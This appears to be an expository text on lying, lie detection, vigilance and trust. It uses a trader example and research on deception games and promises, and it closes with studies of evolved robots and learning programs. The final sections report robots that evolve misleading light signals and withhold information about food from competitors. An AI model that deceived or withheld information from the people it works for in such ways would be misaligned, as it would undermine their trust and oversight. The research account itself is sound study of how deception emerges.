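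The judges were right 54% of the time. They correctly identified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Average accuracy ranged from 31% in the worst group of judges to 73% in the best. Once Bond and DePaulo allowed for chance, the differences between studies were small, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points.

They object to calling this a complete failure because, relative to how much individual judges vary, the ability to tell lies from truths is a larger effect than about 60% of those that social psychologists study. But a person deciding whether to believe a particular message needs to know how often such judgments are right, and they are right only slightly more often than a coin flip.

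One explanation is that people look for the wrong signs. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of people said liars look away, and Levine (2018) notes that this belief is common across cultures, religions and languages. *The Evolution of Testimony* (Michaelian, 2013) cites a review of 46 studies that tested it. Liars looked away more in five, truth-tellers looked away more in six, and there was no relationship in the other 35.

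Training people to detect lies helps little, which suggests that wrong beliefs about the signs of lying are not the main problem. Experience doesn't seem to help much either. Shieber, in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, cites studies in which customs officials, police officers and federal law-enforcement officers were also unreliable. The deeper problem seems to be that the differences between lies and truths are mostly small. Lies tend to be somewhat shorter and less plausible, and the pitch of the voice tends to differ. People are also often wrong about why they suspect someone. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, combined 153 samples and found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent. Looking away, which people often give as their reason for suspecting a lie, is only weakly connected with whom they actually suspect.

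Some research casts doubt on whether people detect lies better outside the laboratory, with friends or when more is at stake. Michaelian reports that studies of close relationships contradict the idea that familiarity makes people good at spotting lies. Bond and DePaulo's figures can't test this, because they left out studies in which sender and judge already knew each other. Shieber cites a later analysis that found lies about equally detectable whatever the setting and however motivated the liar.

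### A few transparent liars

The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains the 54% differently. He links his explanation to what he calls truth-default theory, which holds that people generally believe what they hear and become suspicious only when something prompts them. In Levine's view, most people lie without giving themselves away, while a few are so obvious that nearly everyone catches them. Michaelian reports Levine's comparison with a true-or-false test of 100 questions on which the average student scores 55. If all the students score about the same, it is probably because ten questions are easy enough for everyone and the other ninety are so hard that everyone guesses, rather than because each student knows a tenth of the material.

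The evidence fits this pattern, because senders differ more in how honest they appear than judges differ in skill. A small share of transparent liars is also enough to explain the observed figures. Judges wrongly call 39% of truths lies, and they catch 47% of lies. If they catch every transparent liar and 39% of the others, then 13% of liars have to be transparent.

Because people believe by default, their accuracy also depends on how many messages are true, which researchers call the veracity effect. At Bond and DePaulo's rates, accuracy would be 47% if every message were a lie and 61% if every message were true. An experiment in which half the messages are lies is therefore a poor guide to how accurate people would be where lies are rare. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) uses truth-default theory to reanalyse Bond and DePaulo's data and examines the implications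 of the 50–50 split used in so many of the studies.

We can take a more realistic split from the inspection game. Suppose Tomas judges 1,000 messages, 5% of which are lies, as accurately as the average participant.

| | Seem false | Seem true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 23.5 | 26.5 | 50 |
| Truths | 370.5 | 579.5 | 950 |
| Total | 394 | 606 | 1,000 |

Only 23.5 of the 394 messages that seem false are lies, or about 6%, compared with about 4.4% of those that seem true. So when a message seems false to Tomas, the chance that it is a lie rises only from 5% to 6%. He would be right about 60% of the time if he acted on his impressions, but 95% of the time if he believed every message.

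His impressions are still slightly useful for deciding when to open the sacks. If he inspects only the shipments about which Mara seems to be lying, he spends 0.394 per shipment on inspections and loses another 0.53 to the lies he misses, for a total of about 0.92. Inspecting everything would cost him 1, as would inspecting nothing, so he saves about 8%. Mara could reduce that saving by learning to keep her voice steady.

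### Are speakers honest because listeners are vigilant?

People gain an enormous amount from what others tell them, even though they are bad at spotting lies. Misinformation could reduce those gains, cancel them or turn them into losses. Sperber and colleagues argue that communication stays worthwhile only because listeners are vigilant, meaning that they monitor messages and their sources for signs that either may be misleading. Since people go on communicating, they must be able to adjust their trust well enough to benefit from listening.

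Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Someone walking down a crowded street trusts the people around her not to knock her over. She also tracks where they are heading, mostly unconsciously, and pays closer attention to anyone who looks distracted or aggressive. Sperber and colleagues think that people can trust one another in the street largely because they are all watching, and that conversation works the same way.

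Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert seem to be evidence against this. Participants read statements about the supposed meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Those who were distracted while the signal appeared later tended to remember false statements as true, as Gilbert expected if people automatically believe a statement before they assess it.

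Sperber and colleagues reply that none of the participants had any reason to care whether a Monishna is a star. Checking takes effort, and people won't make that effort for something that makes no difference to them. In 2005 Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment with statements that would matter more if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic belief disappeared. This seems a good answer to the claim that people always believe first. It doesn't show that people are good at telling which statements are false, since the experimenters told them.

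Michaelian distinguishes two versions of the case for vigilance. In the first, lies are so common that listeners who believed everything would be badly misled and communication would collapse. In the second, communication would survive without vigilance, but listeners do better if they can filter out some of the lies. The second version also depends on the assumption that filtering is worth the effort.

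Michaelian then asks how effective vigilance is. It is strongly effective if it is the main reason people usually avoid being deceived, and weakly effective if people look out for deception but mostly avoid it for other reasons. Michaelian thinks the results on lie detection rule out the strong version, and he argues that the other evidence shows only that people look out for deception, not that they detect it. For example, people who see a face for a tenth of a second judge its trustworthiness much as they would with unlimited time (the correlation is 0.73), but a quick and stable judgment can still be wrong. Young children distrust a puppet after an experimenter has told them it is mean, but this doesn't show whether they could have worked that out themselves.

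According to Michaelian, listeners are protected by the fact that speakers are mostly honest. Lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, since the liar has to suppress what she knows, keep her story consistent and watch how the listener reacts. Most people also feel bad about lying. Lies often come out later, through physical evidence or other people, which damages the liar's reputation. When most speakers are honest for these reasons, it makes sense to believe them by default and save careful scrutiny for the rare speaker who behaves strangely.

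Sperber replied to Michaelian in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that speakers are honest largely because listeners are vigilant. If Sperber is right, Michaelian treated speakers' honesty, which is largely a result of checking, as a reason to think that checking matters little.

The inspection game helps to show how Michaelian and Sperber differ. Suppose some senders find lying so unpleasant or tiring that they wouldn't do it even if nobody checked, while the others have Mara's payoffs. If the others send only 3% of all messages, lies can never reach the 5% at which checking becomes worthwhile. Receivers then do best to believe everyone, and they do nothing to keep senders honest, as in Michaelian's account. If the others send 30% of messages, receivers start checking, and lies fall to 5%. Checking accounts for most of that drop, as in Sperber's account.

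Lies would be rare in either population, so their rarity can't settle the dispute. It would help more to know what share of people would lie if they were sure nobody could find out. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as vigilance. Michaelian uses the word only for detecting a lie as it is told, and treats discovering it later as ordinary sensitivity to evidence. But listeners can also keep speakers honest by discovering lies later and refusing to deal with the liars again, which doesn't require skill at reading faces.

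### Vigilance about status

Shieber accepts that people are vigilant but denies that the aim is to find out who is telling the truth. On his reconstruction, Sperber and colleagues argue that vigilance takes effort, so it would be unreasonable unless it served some purpose, and that the only purpose it could serve is to track whether information is reliable. Shieber rejects the last claim because, he says, people judge honesty badly and competence not much better. In one set of studies, adults and children who saw only photographs of politicians picked the one who looked more competent, and their choices matched the election result more than 70% of the time, although looking competent doesn't track actual competence.

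By contrast, people are good at judging status. In one study, participants looked at photographs of pairs of colleagues and guessed who had the higher rank. Their guesses had an average correlation of 0.71 with the truth. Shieber concludes that people watch their conversation partners mainly to keep track of status and protect their own, which he calls "Machiavellian vigilance".

His evidence shows that people pay attention to status, but they could also look out for lies. He also relies mainly on judgments of faces and demeanour, which may reveal little about honesty. Listeners do better when they have more useful information. Sperber and colleagues cite studies in which three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right before, and four-year-olds expect a dishonest informant to give false information. If accurate people gain status, watching status would itself be a rough way of tracking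 the truth.

### Motives, track records and content

Sperber and colleagues agree that people are poor at spotting lies from behaviour, even when the liars are three years old. They say research should instead examine how people adjust their trust to the speaker, the subject and the situation. For example, a person might generally trust Joan about Japanese prints, but trust her less when she has one to sell.

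Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, has developed this defence. In his account, vigilant listeners consider whether a message fits what they already believe and whether good arguments support it. They also consider whether the speaker is likely to know, whether she has their interests at heart and whether they can hold her to account if she is wrong. Bond and DePaulo's judges had almost none of this information because they were watching strangers whose motives and past behaviour they didn't know. Their score of 54% is therefore weak evidence of how well people use such information when they have it.

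Knowing a speaker's motives can help much more than watching her face. Suppose again that 50 of Mara's 1,000 messages are lies, and that all 50 are among the 250 messages in which she would gain by lying. A message in that group has a 20% chance of being false, whereas a suspicious impression in the earlier example raised the chance of a lie only from 5% to 6%. Tomas can ignore her expression and catch every lie by inspecting those 250 shipments, a quarter of the total.

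A partner's track record also helps, and even monkeys use it. Vervet and rhesus monkeys stop acting on alarm calls from an individual that has given a series of false ones. But Michaelian points out that people have direct evidence about a speaker's trustworthiness in only a minority of their dealings. They also often forget who told them something, which lets a liar escape blame when the lie is discovered. A speaker's wider reputation can make up for the lack of direct evidence, but Sperber and colleagues admit that people often accept a reputation only because others do.

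Checking content means comparing a message with what the listener already knows. If Mara says that the coffee stayed dry on a day when Tomas remembers a storm, he has a reason to ask more questions, however calm she looks. Sperber and Mercier argue that reasoning serves this purpose, since it lets speakers argue for their claims and listeners assess the arguments. Michaelian accepts that checking content can catch some lies but thinks it takes too much effort to do often. It also works only when the listener knows something relevant. Tomas depends on Mara most for things he has no other way of knowing, and those are the things she can most safely lie about.

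Even a partner with a known motive and a good record may need more checking when the stakes rise. If lying about a very large order would gain Mara 45 instead of 5, and she would still lose 15 if caught, Tomas would have to inspect three out of four such orders to make honesty as attractive to her as lying.

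## Trusting a partner who may mislead

Sometimes Tomas has to decide whether to buy on Mara's word because he can't inspect the coffee. The sacks may be in another country, or the ship may leave within the hour. Step 6 of the argument is that he must allow for the chance that she is misleading him, though he need not refuse the deal. What he could gain and lose determines how honest she has to be for the deal to be worth taking, and he should estimate her honesty from how often people in her position lie.

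### What it means to trust someone

Tomas relies on both Mara and the crane at the port. He will be disappointed if the crane breaks down, but he will feel betrayed if Mara lies to him. The philosopher Annette Baier used this difference to separate trust from mere reliance in her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*. Her example was Kant, whose walks were so regular that his neighbours could tell the time by them. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them without betraying them, because they relied on his habits and not on his goodwill.

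The sociologist Diego Gambetta treated trust as the probability Tomas assigns to Mara doing what he needs before he can check. The political theorist Russell Hardin was more interested in why Tomas would expect this. On his account, Tomas trusts Mara if he thinks she has her own reasons to take his interests seriously, usually because she wants to keep dealing with him. This kind of trust should run out when a single lie would gain her more than the rest of the relationship is worth to her.

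In *Trust and Cooperation*, Kuipers (2022) uses a definition that leaves room for all three views. To trust someone is to accept vulnerability because one expects good intentions or good behaviour from them. By this definition, a credible threat of punishment can produce cooperation without trust, since it removes the risk of exploitation. Kuipers also draws on a model in which ability, benevolence and integrity make a person seem trustworthy. Mara could be honest but lack the ability to tell damp coffee from dry.

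Gambetta's probability also helps distinguish distrust, blind trust and vigilance. Tomas distrusts Mara if he thinks she is likely to exploit him, and trusts her blindly if nothing he learns could lower his estimate of her honesty. He can be vigilant whether that estimate is high or low.

### How honest a partner has to be

Suppose an honest deal gains Tomas G, a dishonest one loses him L, and p is the chance that Mara is honest. Relying on her is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. That is more than he would get by staying at home if

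p > L / (G + L).

If he stands to gain 10 or lose 40, she has to be more than 80% likely to be honest. If he stands to lose only 10, anything above 50% is enough. (The same rule gives the 55% and the 7/8 in the two stag hunts.)

At a 70% chance of honesty, a single deal with a possible loss of 40 is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so Tomas should refuse it. But suppose he could make five such deals with the same partner, and that seven partners in ten are always honest while the other three cheat at the first opportunity. If he drops any partner who cheats him, he gains 50 from an honest one and loses 40 to a dishonest one, so the five deals are worth 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 40 = 23. With n possible deals, the chance of honesty he needs to break even falls to L / (nG + L), which is 44% for five deals and 17% for twenty.

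This works only because Tomas can learn from the first deal what sort of partner he has. If every partner cheated at random on 30% of deals, he could learn nothing about the second deal from a good first one. Each deal would still be worth −5 on average, and a series of up to five deals, ending at the first betrayal, would be worth about −14.

### Why suspicion can confirm itself

Now suppose that 90% of the traders in the port are honest, but Tomas believes that only 40% are. He expects five deals to be worth 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 40 = −4, so he refuses. In fact they would be worth 41 on average. Since he never deals with anyone, he sees nothing that would change his mind, and each time he refuses, he feels he has just avoided a loss.

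The opposite mistake, trusting too much, corrects itself. If only 40% of traders were honest and Tomas believed that 90% were, he would lose 4 per partner on average and would soon learn from repeated betrayals that he was wrong. An agent that learns only from its own dealings will therefore tend to hold on to mistaken suspicion longer than mistaken trust. It can reduce this problem by watching other people's deals, or by occasionally making a deal so small that a betrayal would do little harm.

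The Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi argues in *Trust and Social Intelligence* that something like this happens to people. Those who distrust others in general avoid risky dealings that might benefit them, and so miss the chance to become better judges of character. Most people seem to think better of suspicion. Yamagishi asked hundreds of Japanese students about two proverbs, one in favour of distrust and the other in favour of trust. Of these students, 66% thought that people who believed the distrustful proverb were smarter, and 54% thought they were more likely to succeed in life.

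### A partner who waits for a bigger prize

Dropping a partner after the first betrayal protects Tomas from someone who cheats early, but it can fail against someone who waits. Suppose he makes four ordinary deals and can then make one ten times as large, with 100 to gain and 400 to lose. Dishonest partners know the large deal is coming and behave honestly until then.

He now learns nothing from four honest deals, because both kinds of partner would have behaved the same way. The chance that his partner is honest is still 70%, and the large deal is worth −50. Taking all five deals is worth 40 − 50 = −10 on average. If half of the dishonest partners were too impatient to wait, four honest deals would raise the chance that his partner is honest to 0.7 / 0.85, or about 82%, which is just enough to justify the large deal.

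A cheat's patience hurts Tomas only because the stakes rise. If all five deals were the same size and the cheat waited until the last, Tomas would gain 40 over the first four and lose 40 on the fifth, so he would break even. A good record is therefore evidence of how a partner will act when facing temptations like those the partner has already faced, and much weaker evidence of how the partner will act when facing larger ones.

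Tomas can limit the damage by never risking more on a deal than he has already earned from the same partner. After four honest deals he has earned 40, enough to cover a betrayal on another ordinary-sized order. If each deal's possible gain stays at a quarter of its possible loss, he can then increase the order by a quarter each time. A betrayal might wipe out his profits, but it can't leave him worse off than if he had never met her. The drawback is that he has to turn down a sudden large order, even from an honest partner.

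Experiments suggest that people cooperate more when they can choose how much to depend on a partner. In *Separating Trust from Cooperation in a Dynamic Relationship*, Yamagishi, Kanazawa and colleagues devised a prisoner's dilemma that gives players this choice. In six studies, players cooperated more than they do in the standard game, with average rates sometimes reaching about 95%.

### Are trusting people gullible?

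*Trust, Gullibility, and Social Intelligence* (Yamagishi, Kikuchi and Kosugi, 1999) reports a series of experiments which found that trusting people notice warning signs more than others do. If they noticed them less, a high starting level of trust would be dangerous. The researchers used a questionnaire to measure general trust, meaning how far a person expects other people to be trustworthy. In one design, participants read stories about someone who was about to act in a trustworthy or untrustworthy way, and estimated how likely the trustworthy act was. Some participants also received information about that person's character.

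Without that information, people high in general trust expected better behaviour than people low in general trust did. When the information was unfavourable, high trusters lowered their estimates more steeply. In other experiments, they were also better at predicting how others would play a prisoner's dilemma.

The steeper drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because high trusters have further to fall. Suppose two people both think that a piece of bad news is four times as likely to be true of a dishonest person as of an honest one. A high truster who starts at 80% should drop by 30 points, to 50%, while a low truster who starts at 30% should drop by about 20 points, to 10%, even though both give the news the same weight. Predicting real choices is a better test, because a person can't do well at it just by starting with high trust.

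Researchers outside Yamagishi's group have reached mixed conclusions. Carter and Weber (2010), in *Generalized trust and lie detection*, tested the idea on lie detection and again found high trusters more accurate. Hayashi and Yosano, in *Trust as an adaptive strategy*, re-examined the story experiments in four studies, concluded that the trust questionnaire was not an appropriate measure for the purpose, and argued that the social intelligence of high and low trusters is symmetrical. The questionnaires also may not measure willingness to trust at all. Yamagishi, Akutsu and colleagues, in *Two-Component model of general trust*, acknowledge that such measures often fail to predict whether people trust others in the laboratory.

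Even if the finding holds, it doesn't show that deciding to trust more makes people better judges of character. Good judges may trust more readily because they expect to notice when something is wrong. But the evidence is a reason not to assume that the most suspicious trader in the port is the hardest to fool.

### Believing what people say by default

Some philosophers think that people are right to start from trust, at least when deciding what to believe. Thomas Reid, writing in the eighteenth century, held that people have two matching natural dispositions, to speak the truth and to believe what they hear. He thought that children believe everything at first, and that experience of lies later limits this credulity without removing it. Tyler Burge gave the view a modern form in *Content Preservation* (1993). He argued that a person is entitled to accept what someone presents as true, even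 without prior evidence that the speaker is reliable, if she understands it and has no stronger reason to reject it.

The opposing view goes back to David Hume, who held that testimony deserves belief only because experience has shown that it usually matches the facts. A common reply is that nobody has enough experience to show this. Tomas has checked very few of the things people have told him, and much of what he knows about who is reliable also came from other people.

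Neither Reid nor Burge says that a hearer is entitled to ignore signs of deceit, so neither view conflicts with the weak conclusion that an agent must allow for a partner who might mislead it. Burge's entitlement gives way to stronger reasons, so a hearer has to be able to recognise them. The dispute is about who has to produce evidence first.

It is harder to say whether Mara's interest in the sale is a reason for doubt. If it is, default trust gives Tomas little help in the mixed-motive dealings where he most needs it. If it isn't, he may be entitled to believe a seller he knows would profit from lying. Separating belief from action removes part of the difficulty. Tomas may reasonably believe that the coffee is dry while putting the chance at 90%. If he stands to gain 10 if it is dry and lose 190 if it isn't, buying makes sense only when the chance is above 95%, so he can believe Mara and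 still decline to buy.

Sperber argues that people trust and stay vigilant at the same time, so he rejects the choice between automatic trust and trust that waits for reasons. According to PERITIA's summary of his lecture, *Watch Dan Sperber on Trust versus Argument*, a good argument can convince even people who don't trust the speaker. But when the audience can't assess the argument, as often happens when experts speak, the speaker can also use it to impress or intimidate.

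### How often people lie when it benefits them

Tomas still needs a number to put into the threshold rule. In *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (2005), the economist Uri Gneezy measured how often people lied for money. A sender knew how two options would divide some money and told a receiver which one would pay the receiver more. The receiver then chose an option without ever seeing the amounts. When a lie could gain the sender $1 and cost the receiver $1, 36% of senders lied. When the same gain would cost the receiver $10, 17% did. When both amounts were $10, 52% lied, so receivers would have done slightly better by choosing the opposite of what they were told.

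These figures may understate how many people were willing to deceive, because a sender who expects disbelief can mislead by telling the truth. In a later run of the game, reported in *Dishonesty under scrutiny* (van de Ven and Villeval, 2015), 45% of all senders sent a false message, compared with 62.5% of those who expected the receiver to believe them. Revealing the sender's identity to an observer made no difference.

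Much more evidence comes from a simpler task. In the version Fischbacher and Heusi (2008) introduced, people roll a die in private, report the result and are paid according to what they report. Nobody can catch an individual liar, but the experimenter can compare all the reports with what fair dice would produce. Honest people get the roll that pays nothing one time in six, and almost nobody lies to report it. Multiplying its share of the reports by six therefore roughly estimates the share of people who are honest. Fischbacher and Heusi estimated that about 39% were fully honest and about 20% lied as much as they could. The rest seem to have lied a little.

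*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combines 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. The paper puts the reports on a scale where 0 is the average payoff if everyone is honest and 1 is the payoff if everyone claims the maximum. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The average would be the same if 23% of people always claimed the maximum and everyone else told the truth, but many liars claimed less than the maximum. In almost every treatment that used a die, people reported the second-highest payoff more often than would be expected by chance.

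People lied about as much when they could gain $50 as when they could gain only a few cents, and those who made repeated reports claimed less, if anything. In new experiments, Abeler and colleagues found that people lied less when the experimenter could see the true result. People lied more when a high result was common enough to be believable, and the estimated share of liars rose by almost 30 percentage points when the chance of a true high result went from 10% to 60%. Of the explanations they tested, only those that combined a wish to be honest with a wish to seem honest fitted all the results.

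The wish to seem honest limits how much comfort Tomas can take from this. When most coffee really is dry, "dry" sounds normal, so Mara has more room to lie. The money in the die studies also usually came from the experimenter rather than a partner, though people behaved much the same in the nearly a dozen studies where it came from another participant. Abeler and colleagues deliberately excluded strategic games, so none of the studies in their meta-analysis involved a listener who might doubt the report. *The truth about lies* (2019), a meta-analysis of 565 experiments, included games with a sender and a receiver, and it describes earlier findings on when people are dishonest as partly contradictory.

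### Promises

Standard theory predicts that a promise won't change how people act in a game they play only once. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested this with a game in which one player decides whether to enter a partnership and the other decides whether to do the work. If the first player stays out, both get $5. If she enters and her partner shirks, she gets nothing and he gets $14. If he works, he gets $10, and she has a 5/6 chance of getting $12 and otherwise gets nothing. So if she enters and gets nothing, she can't be sure that he shirked.

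A player who enters earns $10 on average if her partner works and nothing if he doesn't, so if she cares only about money, she should enter when he is more than 50% likely to work. In a second version, both players got $7 if she stayed out, which raised the threshold to 70%. In some sessions, the partner could first write her a message in his own words.

| Payoff for staying out | Threshold for entering | Worked after promising | Worked without promising, though able to | Worked when no messages were allowed |
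|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 50% | 75% | 56% | 44% |
| $7 | 70% | 83% | 16% | 25% |

Relying on a promise was worthwhile in both versions. In the $7 version, entering returned about $8.30 on average after a promise, compared with $1.60 when the partner could have made one but didn't. The first players mostly acted accordingly, entering 79% of the time after a promise and 37% of the time without one.

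These results look very different from those of the Barcelona prisoner's dilemma, in which senders rarely kept a promise to cooperate. The students there marked a ready-made message and played many rounds, while those in the later experiment wrote their own messages and played once. People may feel more bound by a promise they wrote themselves, but the comparison can't establish that because the games also differ in other ways.

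Charness and Dufwenberg think that people keep promises to avoid guilt. Suppose the partner believes that the first player puts the probability of his working at τ, and let γ be his sensitivity to guilt. Working is worth 10 to him and shirking is worth 14 − 10γτ, so he works if γτ is greater than 0.4. A partner with γ = 0.5 works only if he believes she is more than 80% sure that he will. In all five versions of the experiment, partners who worked, compared with those who shirked, believed that the first players expected more of them.

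If this is right, p can change with how he treats Mara. Showing her that he trusts her may make her more honest, and obvious suspicion may make her less so. The threshold rule leaves this out. Kuipers similarly worries that a game-theoretic model whose payoffs ignore trust will recommend exploiting cooperative partners, which discourages later cooperation.

Other evidence suggests that guilt about disappointing someone is not the only reason people keep promises. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, found that changes in what people thought their partners expected could not explain the effect of promises, and concluded that people like to keep their word for its own sake. Ismayilov reports an experiment in which some messages never reached the first player. When messages were not delivered, 39% of those who had promised were trustworthy, compared with 11% of those who hadn't.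 When messages were delivered, the figures were 59% and 45%.

The undelivered messages also fit the simpler explanation that trustworthy people are more willing to promise. If promising binds people, Tomas should ask Mara for a promise. But if it only reveals who was already trustworthy, a promise he pressed her to make may tell him very little.

### Promises worth thousands of pounds

The British game show *Golden Balls* offers evidence from much higher stakes. Two finalists could talk before each secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that player took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. In *Split or Steal?*, van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) analysed the choices of 574 finalists, who played for more than $20,000 on average.

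Overall, 53% of players split. The rate was 73% for jackpots of up to £500 and fell to about 45% for larger ones, then stayed roughly level as the stakes rose further. £500 would be a very large sum in a laboratory experiment, but it seems to have felt small on the show, so people may judge a temptation by comparing it with what they might have won. Players also chose in front of a television audience, which could have made them kinder or more afraid of looking foolish.

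An explicit promise to split was the best single predictor of splitting, and players who made one were 31 percentage points more likely to split. Promises seem to be less reliable when the host has to extract them. Van den Assem and colleagues cite Belot and colleagues' study of a similar Dutch show, in which voluntary promises predicted cooperation but elicited ones didn't. *Malleable Lies*, another analysis of a high-stakes show, found that players were less likely to cooperate if their statements were conditional or only implied an intention to split. Someone who means to steal but dislikes lying may prefer words they can defend afterwards, such as "I came here to split".

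Players did not cooperate more with opponents who had promised to split. They may have failed to see how informative the promises were. But their choices don't show that they disbelieved the promises, because a selfish player who believed one had the most to gain by stealing.

In earlier rounds, finalists had often lied about how much money their hidden balls contained (41% in the first round alone), and everyone found out. Those who had lied were no more likely to steal in the final, and their opponents treated them no differently. Both sides probably regarded these lies as bluffs, which the game invited. Lying in one setting may therefore be a poor predictor of deceit in another where people take honesty more seriously.

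### A sensible starting level

In most of these experiments, people who could gain by misleading or exploiting someone held back between about half and four-fifths of the time. That rate was usually too low to justify a single deal in which Tomas could gain 10 or lose 40, which requires more than 80%. It was nearly always high enough to justify the first of five such deals, which requires 44%. So a reasonable policy with a stranger is to start with small deals, give extra weight to a clear and unprompted promise, and keep large orders for partners who have already resisted a comparable temptation.

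This could be too optimistic for two reasons. In experiments, researchers assign partners, but in a market, dishonest people may seek out strangers because their old partners have dropped them. The temptations also differ. Gneezy's senders lied three times as often when lying gained them $10 instead of $1, even though the receiver's loss was the same, so Tomas should start with less trust in Mara when she has a lot to gain.

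The figures also come only from people. They seem to depend on guilt, a dislike of lying and a wish to look honest, and an unfamiliar kind of partner may have none of these. Kuipers notes that people speak of trusting a rope or a sensor as well as its manufacturer. With a machine, Tomas might do better to ask whether it works as its makers claim and whether he can trust them, without assuming that the machine would feel bad about misleading him.

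Someone who has no idea how honest a partner is could treat every rate of honesty from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n honest deals and no dishonest ones, the chance that the next deal is honest is then (n + 1) / (n + 2), which is 80% after three deals and 95% after eighteen. The formula assumes that the partner's rate of honesty is the same in every deal, so a partner who is honest only when the stakes are low could deal honestly eighteen times and still cheat on the nineteenth, when the stakes are higher.

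## Robots and learning programs that come to mislead each other

Robots and programs that begin with random behaviour are a better test of where deception comes from than experiments with people or most evolutionary models. Those can't show its origin, because the people already know how to lie and the models include a deceiver among the strategies from the start. If robots or programs come to mislead one another although nobody programmed them to, deception may need only a conflict of interest and some way of influencing others.

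### Robots near food and poison

In artificial evolution, a string of numbers called a genome determines how a robot's sensors control its actions. The first genomes are random. Researchers score the robots on a task, copy the genomes of the best ones, mix pairs of these genomes and add small random changes. They then repeat the process with the new generation.

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, evolved groups of ten robots in an arena three metres square with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. It gained a point for each moment at the food and lost one for each moment at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that other robots could see, without losing points. Only eight of the ten robots could feed at once, so a robot that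 attracted others to the food might lose its own place there.

Floreano and colleagues used groups of either genetically identical or unrelated robots, and copied either the best individual robots or all the robots from the best groups. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, with 500 generations per run. The robots evolved in simulation, but real robots loaded with the evolved genomes behaved the same way.

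Useful signals evolved in three of the four combinations, and those groups scored higher than similar groups whose lights didn't work. In all three, a robot that helped others also helped its own genome to spread. Identical robots carry the same genome, and when researchers copy whole groups, even an unrelated robot's genome spreads only if its group does well.

The meaning of the light was arbitrary. When researchers copied the best groups of identical robots, the robots lit up near food in 12 of the 20 runs and near poison in the other eight. They mostly approached the light in the first case and avoided it in the second. Populations that signalled food scored higher on average, about 260 compared with 197. But no population switched codes in the last 200 generations, because changing how robots signalled or how they responded would have broken the code.

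Misleading signals evolved when the robots were unrelated and researchers copied the best individuals. In all 20 runs, these robots tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 runs they still moved towards blue light. These groups scored lower than similar groups without lights.

Floreano and colleagues suggest that the robots followed misleading blue light because blue light had earlier helped them find food. Early on, robots switched their lights on and off at random. As they got better at finding food, more of them gathered around it, so more blue light came from that area, and robots that approached the light did well. Only then could a robot gain by lighting up elsewhere and drawing competitors away. In line with this explanation, the attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations. Lighting up away from food meets the functional definition of deception, even though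 each robot's controller had only 30 connections.

### Hiding food by dimming the lights

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) looked more closely at unrelated robots selected individually. They measured how well the direction of the blue light predicted the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure rose to 0.12 by generation 16, as robots gathered at the food with their lights flashing at random. It then fell steeply until about generation 46, because robots that lit up less near food had fewer competitors there.

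Even after 500 generations, however, the light still carried some information about the food's location, and robots were still slightly attracted to it. Mitri and colleagues explain this by how lighting up near food and following the light affect each other. When robots follow the light closely, a robot that lights up at the food loses feeding time to the crowd it attracts. As robots dim their lights near food, following the light becomes less useful and robots do it less. A light at the food then attracts few competitors, so selection hardly acts against it, while mutation keeps producing robots that light up there.

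Many robots that rarely flash can also produce as much light as a few that flash often. If eight robots are feeding and each has its light on 12% of the time, roughly the average near food, about one light will be on at the food at any moment. Two wandering robots that are lit half the time produce about the same amount of light, but spread around the arena.

The robots also differed greatly from one another. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never lit up near food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. About a third moved away from blue light, and another 36% were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot.

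The evidence for Mitri and colleagues' explanation is suggestive but not very strong. Selection against lighting up near food was stronger when robots were more attracted to the light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs. In another experiment, they made mutation and the mixing of genomes 100 times rarer halfway through. The robots then lit up near food about a third less often. If new mutations were the main reason the lights stayed on, we might expect a larger drop, although rarer mutation also leaves less variation for selection to act on. The light remained just as informative, because the robots had become better at finding food and more of them gathered there.

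One objection to McNally and Jackson's model of disguised cheats is that it assumes deception becomes harder as it becomes more common. The robot experiment helps answer this objection because nobody built in such a rule. Robots evolved to pay less attention to the light as it became less useful, which reduced the gain from hiding food. But these robots were competing for food rather than deciding whom to help, and they mostly evolved to withhold information rather than send false signals.

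### Programs that never learn to listen

Artificial evolution replaces one generation of robots with another, whereas reinforcement learning changes a program as it gains experience. The program tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. When several programs learn together, each must adapt to partners that are also changing.

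Early attempts to have self-interested programs learn to talk mostly produced meaningless messages rather than lies. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of programs to divide up peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each program had its own values for the items, hidden from the other. They took turns proposing a division until one accepted, and both got nothing if they ran out of turns. In some versions they could see each other's proposals, while in others they could only exchange strings of symbols that had no set meaning and weren't binding.

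In experiments by Cao and colleagues, self-interested programs learned to compromise when they could see each other's proposals. When they could exchange only symbols, they mostly repeated a single one and achieved 75% of the highest possible joint reward, about the same as the 77% they achieved without communicating. A classifier trained to work out the programs' hidden values from their messages was right 21–25% of the time, compared with 20% for a baseline that saw no messages. Programs that each received the pair's combined reward did learn to use the symbols and achieved 99% of the maximum.

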